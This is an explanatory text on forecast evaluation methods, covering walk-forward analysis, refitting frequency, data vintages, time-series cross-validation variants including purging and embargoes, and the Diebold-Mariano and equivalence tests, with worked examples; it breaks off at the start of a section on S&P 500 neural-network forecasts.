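Traders call a version of this walk-forward analysis, which Robert Pardo presented in his 1992 book *Design, Testing and Optimization of Trading Systems*. A trader might find the moving-average length that would have earned the most over three months, test it on the fourth month, then move both periods forward by a month and repeat. The trader combines only the test-month results into one record and judges the strategy by that. Because the periods move forward by the length of the test period, no month appears in the record twice.

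Forecasters have also used the idea to choose between whole methods. *Sliding simulation* runs several methods in parallel and, separately for each horizon, uses the one with the best out-of-sample accuracy to make the next forecast. On 111 series from the M-Competition, an early forecasting contest, this approach beat the contest's best single method by a large margin.

### How often to refit

Refitting at every origin is expensive for large models, and it may not be worth the money. Zanotti (2025), in *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, measured how much accuracy is lost by doing it less often. A global model is a single model that learns from many series at once. He tested ten of them, five standard machine-learning models and five neural networks, on two sets of retail data. One contains 28,298 daily series of Walmart sales, and the other contains 15,053 weekly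 series from online sellers. (Two of the ten were too slow for the daily data.)

One study used an expanding window and moved the forecast origin forward one day or one week at a time. The test period was a full year at the end of the data, so that the results would not depend on the season. The models forecast 28 days or 13 weeks ahead. The study compared ten refitting schedules, from every week to never.

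| | Effect of refitting less often |
|---|---|
| Point forecasts, daily data | Almost no change |
| Point forecasts, weekly data | Often slightly better |
| Forecasts of the range of outcomes | Up to 5–6 percent worse |
| Computing time, monthly refits | Often about 75 percent lower |
| Computing time, no refits | About 90 percent lower |

In *The cost of ensembling* (2025), Zanotti found much the same for averages of several models. He acknowledges that demand in these data was fairly stable, so the results may not carry over to series with breaks. He also took many of the models' settings from top entries in contests on the same data, so the settings benefit from some hindsight, but this should affect all the schedules about equally.

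A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), appears to show that models fitted to one series at a time need refitting far more often. It includes daily series from the M4 contest, covering finance, industry and other fields. Zanotti scaled the errors so that 1 is the typical training-data error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier.

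| | Refit weekly | Never refit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, one model per series | 1.606 | 5.449 |
| Linear regression, one model for all series | 1.578 | 1.584 |

Zanotti attributes the difference to what global models learn across series, but Tashman's distinction suggests another explanation. In the run without refits, the exponential smoothing forecasts for a given date did not change as the origin moved forward, which implies that the models received no new data. By the end of the year they were forecasting about a year ahead, while the regression was still using last week's values. The experiment therefore compares a model that Zanotti neither updated nor recalibrated with one he did update. Spiliotis and Petropoulos, whose earlier work on exponential smoothing he cites, found that less frequent updates did no harm.

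A researcher who plans to refit once a year should refit once a year in her evaluation. If she refits monthly instead, she measures the accuracy of a method she will not use.

### Data vintages

To use vintage data in a walk-forward evaluation, the researcher needs an archive of old data releases. She can arrange it as a table with a row for each quarter and a column for each publication date. At each origin she trains on the column that was current at the time, including its figures for earlier quarters, which the agency may since have revised.

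She must then choose a column to score against. *ForeComp* shows how much this choice matters for the Philadelphia Fed's survey, using root mean squared errors for US output growth from 1985 to 2007.

| Horizon | Error against first release | Error against data one quarter later |
|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | 1.40 | 1.69 |
| 1 quarter ahead | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| 2 quarters ahead | 1.77 | 1.91 |
| 3 quarters ahead | 1.80 | 1.95 |
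| 4 quarters ahead | 1.76 | 1.95 |

The same current-quarter forecasts have a mean squared error 46 percent higher when measured against the later data than against first releases. The survey's lead over an autoregression, a model that forecasts growth from its own past values, also shrinks. The survey's current-quarter error was 19 percent lower than the autoregression's against first releases and 12 percent lower against the later data. If the two forecasts were equally accurate, the probability of a gap at least that large would be 2 percent in the first case and 7 percent in the second, so the survey's lead is significant at the usual 5 percent level only against first releases.

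The right vintage depends on how the forecast will be used. A bond trader who has to react on the morning of the release cares about the first figure, while a historian of the business cycle would want the revised one.

### Air pollution in Elche

*Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón, 2026) compares a single split with a walk-forward evaluation on the same series of daily PM10 levels from a monitoring station in Elche, Spain. PM10 is airborne dust and soot in particles up to 10 micrometres across. The models forecast its level one to seven days ahead.

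They tested XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, and SARIMA, a linear model with a seasonal component. The benchmark was the naive forecast, and they measured each model's **skill** against it:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{model's error}}{\text{naive forecast's error}}$$

A skill of 0.25 means an error 25 percent lower than the naive forecast's, and a negative skill means a higher one.

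They first trained XGBoost a single time, on 1,645 days from 2017 to 2022, and tested it on 325 days from 2023. Its skill was between 0.23 and 0.30 at every horizon. They then walked forward through 2020 to 2023 in 47 monthly steps, with an expanding window. At one day ahead, XGBoost's average skill fell to −0.19, and it failed to beat the naive forecast in 34 of the 47 months. Its average skill was close to zero at two to four days and between 0.07 and 0.14 at five to seven. SARIMA had positive skill at every horizon, from 0.03 at one day to 0.20 at six, and beat XGBoost at all of them.

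The title slightly overstates the result. The paper reports a single-split score only for XGBoost, so the ranking that reversed is XGBoost's lead over the naive forecast. It also covers only one station and includes no significance tests, as it acknowledges.

It is also unclear why XGBoost did so much worse. Monthly refitting should have helped it, if anything. The two tests cover different dates, and the early walk-forward months had far less training data, partly because about half of the 2017 readings are missing. The algorithm printed in the paper may also put the models at a disadvantage, because it fits them to data up to the day before the origin, while the naive forecast repeats the value from the origin itself. If the actual code does the same, the naive forecast had one more day of data, which would matter most one day ahead, where XGBoost did worst. SARIMA would have had the same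 disadvantage, but it still came out slightly ahead. Scoring the walk-forward forecasts on 2023 alone would show how much of XGBoost's drop came from the choice of dates.

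## Can ordinary cross-validation be used on time series?

Ordinary cross-validation can give a fair estimate of forecast accuracy on a time series only when the model uses nothing but the series' own past values, its errors are uncorrelated, and the series is stationary.

In **k-fold cross-validation**, the researcher shuffles her rows and splits them into $k$ equal groups, or folds. Suppose she has 120 rows, each pairing one quarter's inflation with the four quarters before it, and chooses $k = 5$. She fits the model to the 96 rows outside the first fold and scores it on the 24 rows inside. She does the same for the other four folds and averages the five scores. In the extreme version, **leave-one-out**, every fold is a single row.

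The attraction is that she tests the model on all 120 rows and still trains on 80 percent of them each time. A time-ordered test cannot do this. If its first test row comes after row 80, the model has at most two thirds of the data to train on and the tests cover at most one third, so the two fractions add up to no more than 1. Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, turns this into a general rule:

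$$\alpha + \beta \leq 1 + \Lambda$$

Here $\alpha$ is the smallest fraction of the sample that any fold trains on, and $\beta$ is the fraction that the tests cover. $\Lambda$ is the largest fraction of the sample that any fold uses for training and that comes after one of its test rows. Five-fold cross-validation has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 1$, so $\Lambda$ must be at least 0.8. The fold that tests on the earliest row trains almost entirely on later rows.

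The usual justification for k-fold cross-validation assumes that rows are independent, but rows of a time series are not. The outcome in one row is an input in the next four, and a surprise in one quarter may carry over into the next. If the training rows on either side of a test row contain part of its noise, the model can learn noise it should not be able to predict.

### When shuffling does no harm

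Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series* that standard k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models as long as the errors are uncorrelated.

To see why, write the outcome as $y_t = g(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$, where $x_t$ holds the past values, $g$ is the true relationship and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$ that nobody can predict from the past. Let $\hat{g}_{-t}$ be the model fitted without row $t$. Its expected squared error on that row is

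$$E\left[(y_t - \hat{g}_{-t}(x_t))^2\right] = \sigma^2 + E\left[(g(x_t) - \hat{g}_{-t}(x_t))^2\right] - 2E\left[\varepsilon_t\,\hat{g}_{-t}(x_t)\right]$$

The error of a real forecast also includes the first two terms, the noise and the error from an imperfect fit. The last term, which is subtracted, is the leak. If the fitted model's forecast tends to be high when the noise in the test row is high, the amount subtracted is positive and the reported error is too small.

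If the errors are correlated, $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ resembles $\varepsilon_t$, so a model trained on row $t+1$ picks up some of the noise in row $t$. If they are uncorrelated, the model can't learn about that noise in this way. Row $t+1$ still contains $y_t$ as an input, but this matters much less because the model is learning how outcomes depend on inputs.

It does matter slightly, though. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, points out that $y_t$ contains $\varepsilon_t$, so $\varepsilon_t$ influences the estimated coefficients through every later row that uses $y_t$ as an input. The last term is therefore generally not zero, even if the model is correct and the errors are unpredictable from the past. It is zero for the final row of the sample, because all its training rows come earlier. The bias can differ between models and so change which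 one is selected.

Lusompa proves that the bias exists but does not measure its size, and the bias disappears as the sample grows. Bergmeir and colleagues simulated 1,000 stationary series of 200 values from each of three processes. When the model was correctly specified, cross-validation estimated the true error better than a single time-ordered split did, which suggests that the bias is small at this length. However, a single split is a weak benchmark because it tests the model from only one origin.

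### What breaks the result

A model that is too simple leaves part of the pattern in its errors, which makes them correlated. Suppose each value of a series is 0.9 times the last one plus noise, and a researcher with 100 values forecasts the next one with their average. Leave-one-out cross-validation gives a squared error of 0.84 times the variance of the series. Her expected squared error on the next value is 0.99 times the variance, so the estimate is 15 percent too low. If she adds the last value as an input, the errors become uncorrelated and the underestimate almost disappears.

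*lassopack* (2019) describes a package for the statistics program Stata that fits models with a penalty on large coefficients. It advises Stata users that k-fold cross-validation is suitable for autoregressions with too many lags, as long as nothing else is badly wrong with them.

The standard check is the Ljung-Box test, which adds up the squared autocorrelations $r_j$ of $n$ errors over $m$ lags:

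$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{r_j^2}{n-j}$$

With 120 errors and an autocorrelation of 0.3 at the first lag, $Q$ is 11.1, far above the 5 percent threshold of 3.84 for one lag. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend applying the test to the out-of-sample errors, and add that a model that fails needs improving anyway because it has not used all the information in the data. The function *CVar*, by Caceres and Hyndman, in the R package *forecast*, runs k-fold on an autoregression and also reports the test result. Passing the test gives little reassurance when the series is short, which is when k-fold is most useful. With 120 errors, for example, the test will usually miss a first-lag autocorrelation below about 0.18.

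The result also fails for forecasts several steps ahead, even with the right model, because the forecast periods overlap. It fails too when the date is an input, because the model can then interpolate.

Some models cannot run on shuffled data. Exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks process a series in order and carry a state forward, so they have trouble with the gaps that random test rows leave.

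Non-stationarity is harder to correct for. In the earlier inflation example, a random split hid most of the loss of accuracy caused by a shift in the average. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest first removing the non-stationary part, for example by subtracting a predictable trend or modelling changes instead of levels, and then cross-validating what is left. This works only if what is left is stationary.

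### Blocks, gaps and purging

Statisticians have proposed several ways to separate test rows from neighbouring training rows. The table shows each method on 20 months of data, with a fold of four test months where the method allows it.

| Method | Test months | Months removed | Training months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled k-fold | 2, 7, 12, 15 | None | The other 16 |
| Modified k-fold | 2, 7, 12, 15 | 1, 3, 6, 8, 11, 13, 14, 16 | 4, 5, 9, 10, 17–20 |
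| Blocked k-fold | 9–12 | None | 1–8, 13–20 |
| h-block | 10 | 8, 9, 11, 12 | 1–7, 13–20 |
| hv-block | 9–12 | 7, 8, 13, 14 | 1–6, 15–20 |
| Purged, with embargo | 9–12 | 7, 8, 13–16 | 1–6, 17–20 |

**Modified k-fold** shuffles the months, then deletes every training month within a set distance of a test month. In this example the distance is one month, which removes half of the training data, so the model may underfit.

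**Blocked k-fold** cross-validation cuts the series into consecutive stretches without shuffling, so only the months at the edges of each stretch have close neighbours in the training data. **h-block** cross-validation tests one month at a time and leaves the $h$ months on each side of it out of the training data. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) recommends a version of h-block for models with correlated errors. **hv-block** cross-validation tests a whole block and leaves out the months next to it.

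**Purged cross-validation** comes from finance, where Marcos López de Prado set it out in his 2018 book *Advances in Financial Machine Learning*. In finance the outcome often covers several periods, such as the return over the next three months. Purging deletes each training month whose outcome period overlaps that of a test month:

1. The test months are 9 to 12, so their outcomes cover months 10 to 15.
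2. Month 7's outcome covers months 8 to 10, and month 8's covers 9 to 11. Both overlap, so both months go.
3. Months 13 and 14 go for the same reason.
4. An **embargo** then deletes a few more months after the test block, here months 15 and 16, because their inputs may still reflect what happened during the test.

Li tested several of these methods on data that contain nothing to predict. Each simulated series had 3,000 random daily returns, and the outcome to forecast was the total return over the next 20 days. The inputs were moving averages of past returns, which change slowly, so consecutive days have similar inputs. The model's forecast was the outcome of the training day with the most similar inputs. The table shows the average correlation between forecasts and outcomes over eight such series. A valid test should give a correlation of about zero.

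| Method | Reported correlation |
|---|---|
| Shuffled five-fold | 0.318 |
| Blocked five-fold | 0.004 |
| Purged five-fold | 0.000 |
| Walk-forward, with a gap | 0.017 |
| Last 20 percent, with a gap | 0.044 |

Only the shuffled result is clearly different from zero. The blocked version trained on just as much future data, so the spurious result came from how close that data was to the test days. When Li deleted two days on each side of every test day, a spurious correlation of 0.340 fell to 0.134. Deleting six days reduced it to 0.040, and deleting 14 days eliminated it.

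A model that copies its nearest neighbour is close to a worst case for shuffled cross-validation, while a long series favours blocked cross-validation. Five blocks of 600 days have only four internal borders, so about 5 percent of the test days lie within 20 days of training data. That share is larger for shorter series with more blocks, as in the earlier temperature example.

### Which method comes closest on real data?

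Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared 11 ways of estimating a model's future error. They used 62 real series, most with 1,000 to 3,000 values, including water consumption in Porto, hospital energy use, river flows and share prices.

For each series, they set aside the last 30 percent and applied every method to the first 70 percent to estimate the model's error. They then refitted the model to all of the first 70 percent and measured its actual error on the last 30 percent. The best method was the one whose estimate came closest to the actual error. The model was a rule-based regression that used only past values, and two other kinds of model led to similar conclusions.

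| Series | Most accurate estimates, by average rank |
|---|---|
| All 62 | Repeated holdout, then single holdout |
| 31 stationary | Shuffled k-fold, then repeated holdout |
| 31 non-stationary | Repeated and single holdout, with shuffled k-fold among the worst |

A holdout is a single time-ordered split. **Repeated holdout** picks ten random dates, trains on the stretch before each one and tests on the stretch after it. Cross-validation tended to underestimate the error, while the time-ordered methods tended to overestimate it. The overestimate is to be expected, since those methods train on less data than the final model does.

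In the 2020 version of their study, which covers 174 real series, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič recommend blocked cross-validation for stationary series and repeated holdout for non-stationary ones.

Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in the study did nothing to handle non-stationarity, and that carefully validating a poor model has little point. The objection seems only partly fair, because the 2019 version lists 33 of the 62 series as differenced, meaning replaced by their period-to-period changes, which steadies the average level. Shifts in volatility or seasonal patterns would remain after differencing. A bigger limitation is that each series supplies only one "true" error, from one final stretch, so luck in that stretch affects the ranking. The ranks also varied a lot from series to series.

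### Many paths through one history

A walk-forward evaluation of a trading strategy produces one track record. If that record contains a long bull market, the strategy may look good only because of it. **Combinatorial purged cross-validation**, also from López de Prado, produces many records from the same data.

The researcher cuts the series into $N$ consecutive groups and uses every possible choice of $m$ groups as a test set. She trains on the remaining groups after purging and an embargo. With $N = 6$ and $m = 2$ there are 15 splits. Each group is in the test set five times, so she can join the test results into five complete records, or paths, each covering the whole period. In general, the number of paths is

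$$\frac{m}{N}\binom{N}{m}$$

*Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024) divided its data into 10 groups and tested on eight at a time, which gives 45 splits and 36 paths, and set both the purge and the embargo at 21 trading days. The spread of results across paths, such as how many lost money, can help identify strategies that did well only because of one lucky sequence. This problem grows with the number of strategies tried.

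*Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which the method limited overfitting better than its rivals, and describes walk-forward evaluation as still the industry standard for realistic simulation. The comparison used synthetic data, in which markets change only in the ways the researchers programmed.

The 36 paths are less evidence than they seem because they all reuse the same returns. If the data contain one financial crisis, every path contains that crisis. The method also reduces the training data. In the asset-allocation study, each model trained on about three and a half years of data.

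The main objection is that most of the models train on data from after the period they are tested on. Purging and embargoes remove the overlap between neighbouring periods, but a model tested on 2008 may still have learned from 2009 to 2020 how markets behave after a crash. Li argues that no gap can fix this if the market changes over time. Such a test shows whether a type of model could have fitted that era, but only a time-ordered test can answer the investor's question, "could you have made that money at the time".

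### Choosing a method

Hewamalage and colleagues prefer walk-forward evaluation unless the series is short. Li prefers it whenever the series may be changing or someone will quote the result as expected performance, but allows purged k-fold for choosing between models on stationary data. Li also rules out shuffling for any series with serial dependence. This is stricter than the proof by Bergmeir and colleagues requires, and Li's theory includes their result as a valid special case.

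A researcher can combine this advice as follows:

1. If the series is long enough for a walk-forward evaluation, or if its behaviour keeps changing even after she has removed trends and seasonality, she should use walk-forward.
2. If the series is short and looks stationary, she can use blocked k-fold, deleting rows on both sides of each test block. Li suggests a gap equal to the forecast horizon plus two or three times the number of periods it takes the series' autocorrelation to halve.
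3. If the gaps would delete too much of a short series, she can cut it into fewer blocks. She can also use k-fold without gaps, shuffled or not, if the model uses only past values, forecasts one step ahead and passes the Ljung-Box test.
4. If she uses any form of cross-validation to choose a model or its settings, she should keep the most recent stretch of data out of it and take the accuracy she reports from that stretch.

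These rules come from work on models fitted to one series at a time. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) found no earlier studies of cross-validation for global models, which learn from many series at once, so walk-forward evaluation is the safer default for them.

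## When is a lower forecast error more than luck?

A walk-forward evaluation of two forecasts gives one loss differential for each forecast origin, and the average of these differentials shows which forecast did better in the test period. The Diebold-Mariano (DM) test divides that average by its standard error, which measures how far the average typically differs from its expected value by chance. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, a researcher rejects equal predictive accuracy at the 5 percent level.

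The test first appeared in Diebold and Mariano's *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I* (1991), a discussion paper of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. Diebold recalls that *Econometrica* rejected it after a long delay, with a quarter-page report whose writer was bewildered that anyone would care about the subject. Another journal published it in 1995 and later reprinted it as one of the ten most influential papers from the journal's first twenty years.

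Unlike earlier tests, the Diebold-Mariano test works with a wide variety of loss functions, and the forecast errors may be biased, serially correlated or correlated with each other. Correlation between the two forecasts' errors matters a lot because forecasters usually miss many of the same surprises. The test accounts for it by using only the loss differential, which is the difference between the two forecasts' losses in each period. If each forecast's loss has a variance of 10 and the two losses have a correlation of 0.8, the differential has a variance of 10 + 10 − 2 × 8 = 4. If the losses were uncorrelated, it would be 20.

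### Ten differentials by hand

Suppose two methods each make ten one-step-ahead forecasts, and the loss differentials are

3, −1, 2, 0, 4, −2, 1, 3, −1, 1.

Forecast 2 wins six times, forecast 1 wins three times, and they tie once. The test takes five steps:

1. The differentials add up to 10, so their mean is $\bar{d} = 1.0$.
2. Subtracting the mean from each one leaves 2, −2, 1, −1, 3, −3, 0, 2, −2, 0.
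3. The squares of these add up to 36, so the variance is 36/10 = 3.6.
4. The standard error of the mean is $\sqrt{3.6/10} = 0.6$.
5. The DM statistic is 1.0/0.6 = 1.67.

The threshold of 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many differentials is approximately normally distributed even if the individual differentials are not. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, the statistic therefore approximately follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and falls outside ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

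A statistic of 1.67 is not significant at the 5% level. Its **p-value**, the probability of a statistic at least that far from zero if the forecasts are equally accurate, is about 0.10. Ten forecasts are also too few for the normal approximation to be reliable, and the usual small-sample corrections make the test stricter.

### The long-run variance

Step 4 treats the differentials as uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the variance of their sum also includes the covariance of every pair. Three differentials have three variances, four covariances between neighbours and two between the first and the last (each pair counts twice). With $\gamma_j$ for the covariance between differentials $j$ periods apart, the variance of the mean of $P$ differentials is

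$$\text{Var}(\bar{d}) = \frac{1}{P}\left[\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{P-1}\left(1 - \frac{j}{P}\right)\gamma_j\right]$$

As $P$ grows, the term in square brackets approaches the long-run variance, $\sigma^2 = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{\infty}\gamma_j$. The general form of the statistic is therefore

$$DM = \frac{\bar{d}}{\sqrt{\hat{\sigma}^2/P}}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}^2$ is an estimate of the long-run variance. The researcher can't estimate it by adding up all the sample autocovariances, because that total is always zero. Diebold and Mariano recommended stopping at lag $h-1$, since good forecasts made $h$ steps ahead share surprises only with the $h-1$ forecasts on either side. One step ahead there is nothing to add, so the variance of 3.6 is enough.

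Now suppose the forecasts are for two steps ahead and the same ten numbers come in a different order: 3, 4, 3, 1, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2. The mean is still 1.0 and the variance is still 3.6, but wins now come in runs. The autocovariance at lag 1 is 2.6, so the long-run variance is 3.6 + 2 × 2.6 = 8.8. The standard error rises to 0.94 and the statistic falls to 1.07.

In the original order, the autocovariance at lag 1 is −2.3. For two-step forecasts, the estimated long-run variance would be 3.6 − 4.6 = −1.0, which has no real square root. *ForeComp* warns that this estimator can be negative, and offers others that give less weight to longer lags and cannot be negative.

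Two models can therefore reduce the average loss by the same amount but have different DM statistics. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) interprets a higher statistic as a sign of a more consistent lead, but notes that the test treats unusually good and unusually bad results alike, so an unusually good one can lower the statistic. If the fifth differential were 14 instead of 4, forecast 2's average lead would double to 2.0, but the standard error would more than double, and the statistic would fall from 1.67 to 1.47.

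### The test as a regression

The researcher can get the same statistic from a regression of the loss differential on a constant:

$$d_t = \mu + u_t$$

The mean of the differentials is the $\mu$ that minimises the sum of $(d_t - \mu)^2$, so it is also the least squares estimate. The DM statistic is then the t-statistic on the constant, if the standard error allows for autocorrelation and changing variance. Ordinary regression software divides the sum of squared deviations, 36, by 9 rather than 10, so it gives 1.58 for the ten differentials instead of 1.67.

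Diebold notes that the regression is easy to extend. For example, if one forecast might do better in recessions, a researcher can add a variable that marks them.

Most statistics packages include the Diebold-Mariano test. The R function documented in *Diebold-Mariano test for predictive accuracy* takes two series of forecast errors, the horizon, and the power to which it raises the errors, usually 1 or 2. The default horizon is 1, so a researcher who tests four-quarter-ahead forecasts without changing it gets a standard error that ignores the overlap between successive forecasts.

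### One assumption

The test's only assumption is that the loss differential is covariance stationary. Its mean must be the same in every period, its variance must be finite and above zero, and the covariance between two differentials must depend only on how far apart in time they are.

The losses themselves need not be stationary. Diebold writes each loss as a shared part $x_t$ plus a part of its own:

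$$L_{1t} = x_t + \varepsilon_{1t}, \qquad L_{2t} = x_t + \varepsilon_{2t}$$

Any component common to both models' losses cancels in the differential, leaving $\varepsilon_{1t} - \varepsilon_{2t}$. A crisis that raises both losses by 20 therefore leaves the differential unchanged, and the common component cancels even if it follows a random walk.

This works when the shock adds the same amount to both losses. If it adds the same amount to both errors, the differential in squared error can still change. The GDP revision, for example, added 0.9 to both errors and nearly doubled the differential. A volatile period can therefore distort the differential by magnifying the effect of an existing gap between the forecasts.

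Diebold thinks the assumption is never exactly true but often a good approximation, and he stresses that researchers can check it. They can plot the differentials over time, look at their autocorrelations, and test for trends and structural breaks. They can also quickly compare the two halves of the test period. The first five of the ten differentials average 1.6 and the last five 0.4. The gap of 1.2 is about one standard error, so there is little sign of a change, although a change would be hard to detect with only ten differentials.

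If the mean does change, the test usually becomes too cautious. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, proved that its size then falls to zero in large samples and that it can lose power. Suppose forecast 2 leads by 3 on average for 20 quarters, forecast 1 then leads by 1 for 20 quarters, and the independent noise has a variance of 1. Forecast 2's average lead is 1, with a true standard error of 0.16, which would give a statistic of 6.3. The usual estimator measures every quarter against the overall mean, so it counts the shift as noise. With three lags, as for forecasts four quarters ahead, the estimated long-run variance is about 25 instead of 1, and the statistic falls to about 1.25.

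Harvey and colleagues solve this by measuring each differential against a local average of nearby quarters. They test whether the forecasts are equally accurate on average over the whole period, even if each leads at different times. A researcher may care more about when each forecast leads than about the average. Demetrescu and colleagues found that the Philadelphia survey beats simple statistical forecasts mainly in recessions and is about level with them otherwise. The DM test cannot detect either forecast's lead if the two leads exactly cancel out over the whole period.

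The derivation also assumes a single series of differentials in time order. Many benchmarks instead pool errors from thousands of series, which is why *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) does not use the name Diebold-Mariano for its own comparisons. Pooled errors are rarely independent, because one bad month can affect every series at once.

A simple solution is to average the differentials across all series in each period and test the averages. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* did this for its 1,887 marketplace customers. In a test on 66,068 pooled errors, 19 of 24 rival methods were significantly better than the one the firm uses. All 19 were still significantly better when the test used 25 monthly averages instead.

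### A different loss, a different winner

The DM test compares forecasts under the loss the researcher chooses, and that choice can decide the winner.

In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulates 100,000 days of a volatile asset value, the square of a normal variable whose variance changes daily. His statistician knows the true variance and forecasts the true mean every day, his optimist always forecasts 5, and his pessimist always forecasts 0.05. The table shows their average losses. Relative error is the absolute error divided by the forecast.

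| | Squared error | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | **5.07** | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | **0.87** |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | **0.96** | 19.24 |

Each of them wins once, although the optimist and the pessimist know nothing about the asset. The pessimist wins on absolute error because forecasting the median minimizes the expected absolute error, and in this skewed distribution the median is only 0.455 times the mean. On most days the outcome is therefore well below the statistician's forecast. If she had known that absolute error would decide the contest, she would have forecast the median and scored 0.86.

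Agreeing to forecast the mean still leaves a choice of loss, because squared error is only one of many losses that are lowest on average when the forecast is the mean. Another, common in work on volatility, is $y/x - \ln(y/x) - 1$, for an outcome $y$ and a forecast $x$. Suppose the true mean is 2, forecast A is always 1 and forecast B is always 3.5. The table shows how much higher the average loss of each is than that of a forecast of 2.

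| | Squared error | $y/x - \ln(y/x) - 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast A: 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Forecast B: 3.5 | 2.25 | 0.13 |

A wins under the first loss and B under the second, which penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily. According to *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026), Andrew Patton showed that the ranking can reverse like this whenever a model is wrong, its coefficients contain estimation error, or each forecaster knows something the other does not. Almost every real comparison meets at least one of these conditions.

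The model with the lowest absolute error in a test case often does not have the lowest squared error. *QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark with 232,200 test cases, found that the same model was best on both measures in only 54.4 percent of them. The overall rankings were very similar, with the same model first on both, so most of the disagreement disappears when results are averaged over many cases.

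A significant DM result can contradict a ranking based on a different error measure. In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, the average error of LightGBM, a machine-learning method, was 17 percent lower than that of the firm's own method on a measure that squares errors and scales them for each customer. LightGBM was significantly worse in the DM test, which used absolute errors pooled across customers.

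Researchers should therefore choose the loss function before they look at the results. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) recommends this to stop anyone from manipulating the ranking, and adds that forecasters should know the loss function in advance. If the user knows how much different errors would hurt her, the loss function should reflect that. For example, a shop that loses more from an empty shelf than from unsold stock should penalise forecasts that are too low more heavily than forecasts that are too high.

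### What a failure to reject means

The ten differentials did not produce a significant result, but that does not show that the two forecasts are equally accurate. A 95 percent **confidence interval** contains every value of the expected differential that the test would not reject:

$$1.0 \pm 1.96 \times 0.6 = (-0.18,\ 2.18)$$

The interval contains both zero and 2, which is twice forecast 2's observed lead, so the data are consistent with either no difference or a large one.

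A lower mean squared error can be weak evidence that a forecast is better. In Diebold's inflation example, the two mean squared errors are 1.80 and 1.92. If both sets of forecast errors are normal and independent over time, and the two squared errors have a correlation of 0.8, this gap would become significant only after about 745 quarters, or 186 years. For 40 quarters to be enough, the correlation would have to be about 0.99.

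People often read a non-significant result as proof of no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all of which based that conclusion on a non-significant test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results*, call this misinterpretation one of the most widespread in the scientific literature.

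No test can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an **equivalence test** can show that it is too small to matter. The researcher sets a margin, $\Delta$, the largest difference she is willing to ignore. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, so she can call the forecasts equivalent only if she rejects it.

The usual procedure is two one-sided tests, one against a difference of $-\Delta$ or lower and one against a difference of $\Delta$ or higher:

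$$t_L = \frac{\bar{d} + \Delta}{\text{SE}}, \qquad t_U = \frac{\bar{d} - \Delta}{\text{SE}}$$

She concludes that the forecasts are equivalent at the 5 percent level if $t_L$ is above 1.645 and $t_U$ is below −1.645. With the ten differentials and a margin of 0.5, $t_L$ is 2.5 but $t_U$ is 0.83, so she cannot conclude equivalence.

Running two tests normally requires a stricter threshold, but *Multiple testing* (2026) explains why it is unnecessary here. The true difference cannot be both below $-\Delta$ and above $\Delta$, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true and can be wrongly rejected.

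Equivalently, one can check whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. Lakens combines this check with the ordinary test, which gives four possible conclusions. The table shows one example of each for a margin of 0.5, and the last row is for the ten differentials.

| Mean | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.91 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.99 | Different |
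| 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.19 to 0.39 | −0.15 to 0.35 | Equivalent |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.04 to 0.36 | 0.07 to 0.33 | Different, but by too little to matter |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | −0.18 to 2.18 | 0.01 to 1.99 | Undecided |

The third row becomes more common as samples grow, because with enough data almost any difference is significant.

She has to fix the margin before she sees the data. Otherwise she can always choose one wide enough for the methods to count as equivalent, and for the ten differentials a margin of 2 would be enough. In forecasting, a natural margin is the gain in accuracy that would just repay the cost of switching methods. Drug regulators use a fixed range, according to Tomek and colleagues, and count a generic drug as equivalent if the 90 percent interval for its ratio to the original lies between 0.80 and 1.25.

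If no practical threshold exists, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the study has a good chance of detecting. A drawback is that a researcher with less data gets a wider margin.

Establishing equivalence also takes a lot of data. If the differentials have a variance of 3.6 and the margin is 0.5, a researcher needs about 124 uncorrelated differentials for an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence, even when the two forecasts are equally accurate.

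### Neural networks and the S&P 500

*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) shows how to interpret a non-significant DM test. The study uses data from 2006 to 2025, including interest rates, unemployment and measures of market volatility, to forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500. It tests recurrent neural networks (RNNs) and LSTMs, a type of RNN designed to retain information for longer.

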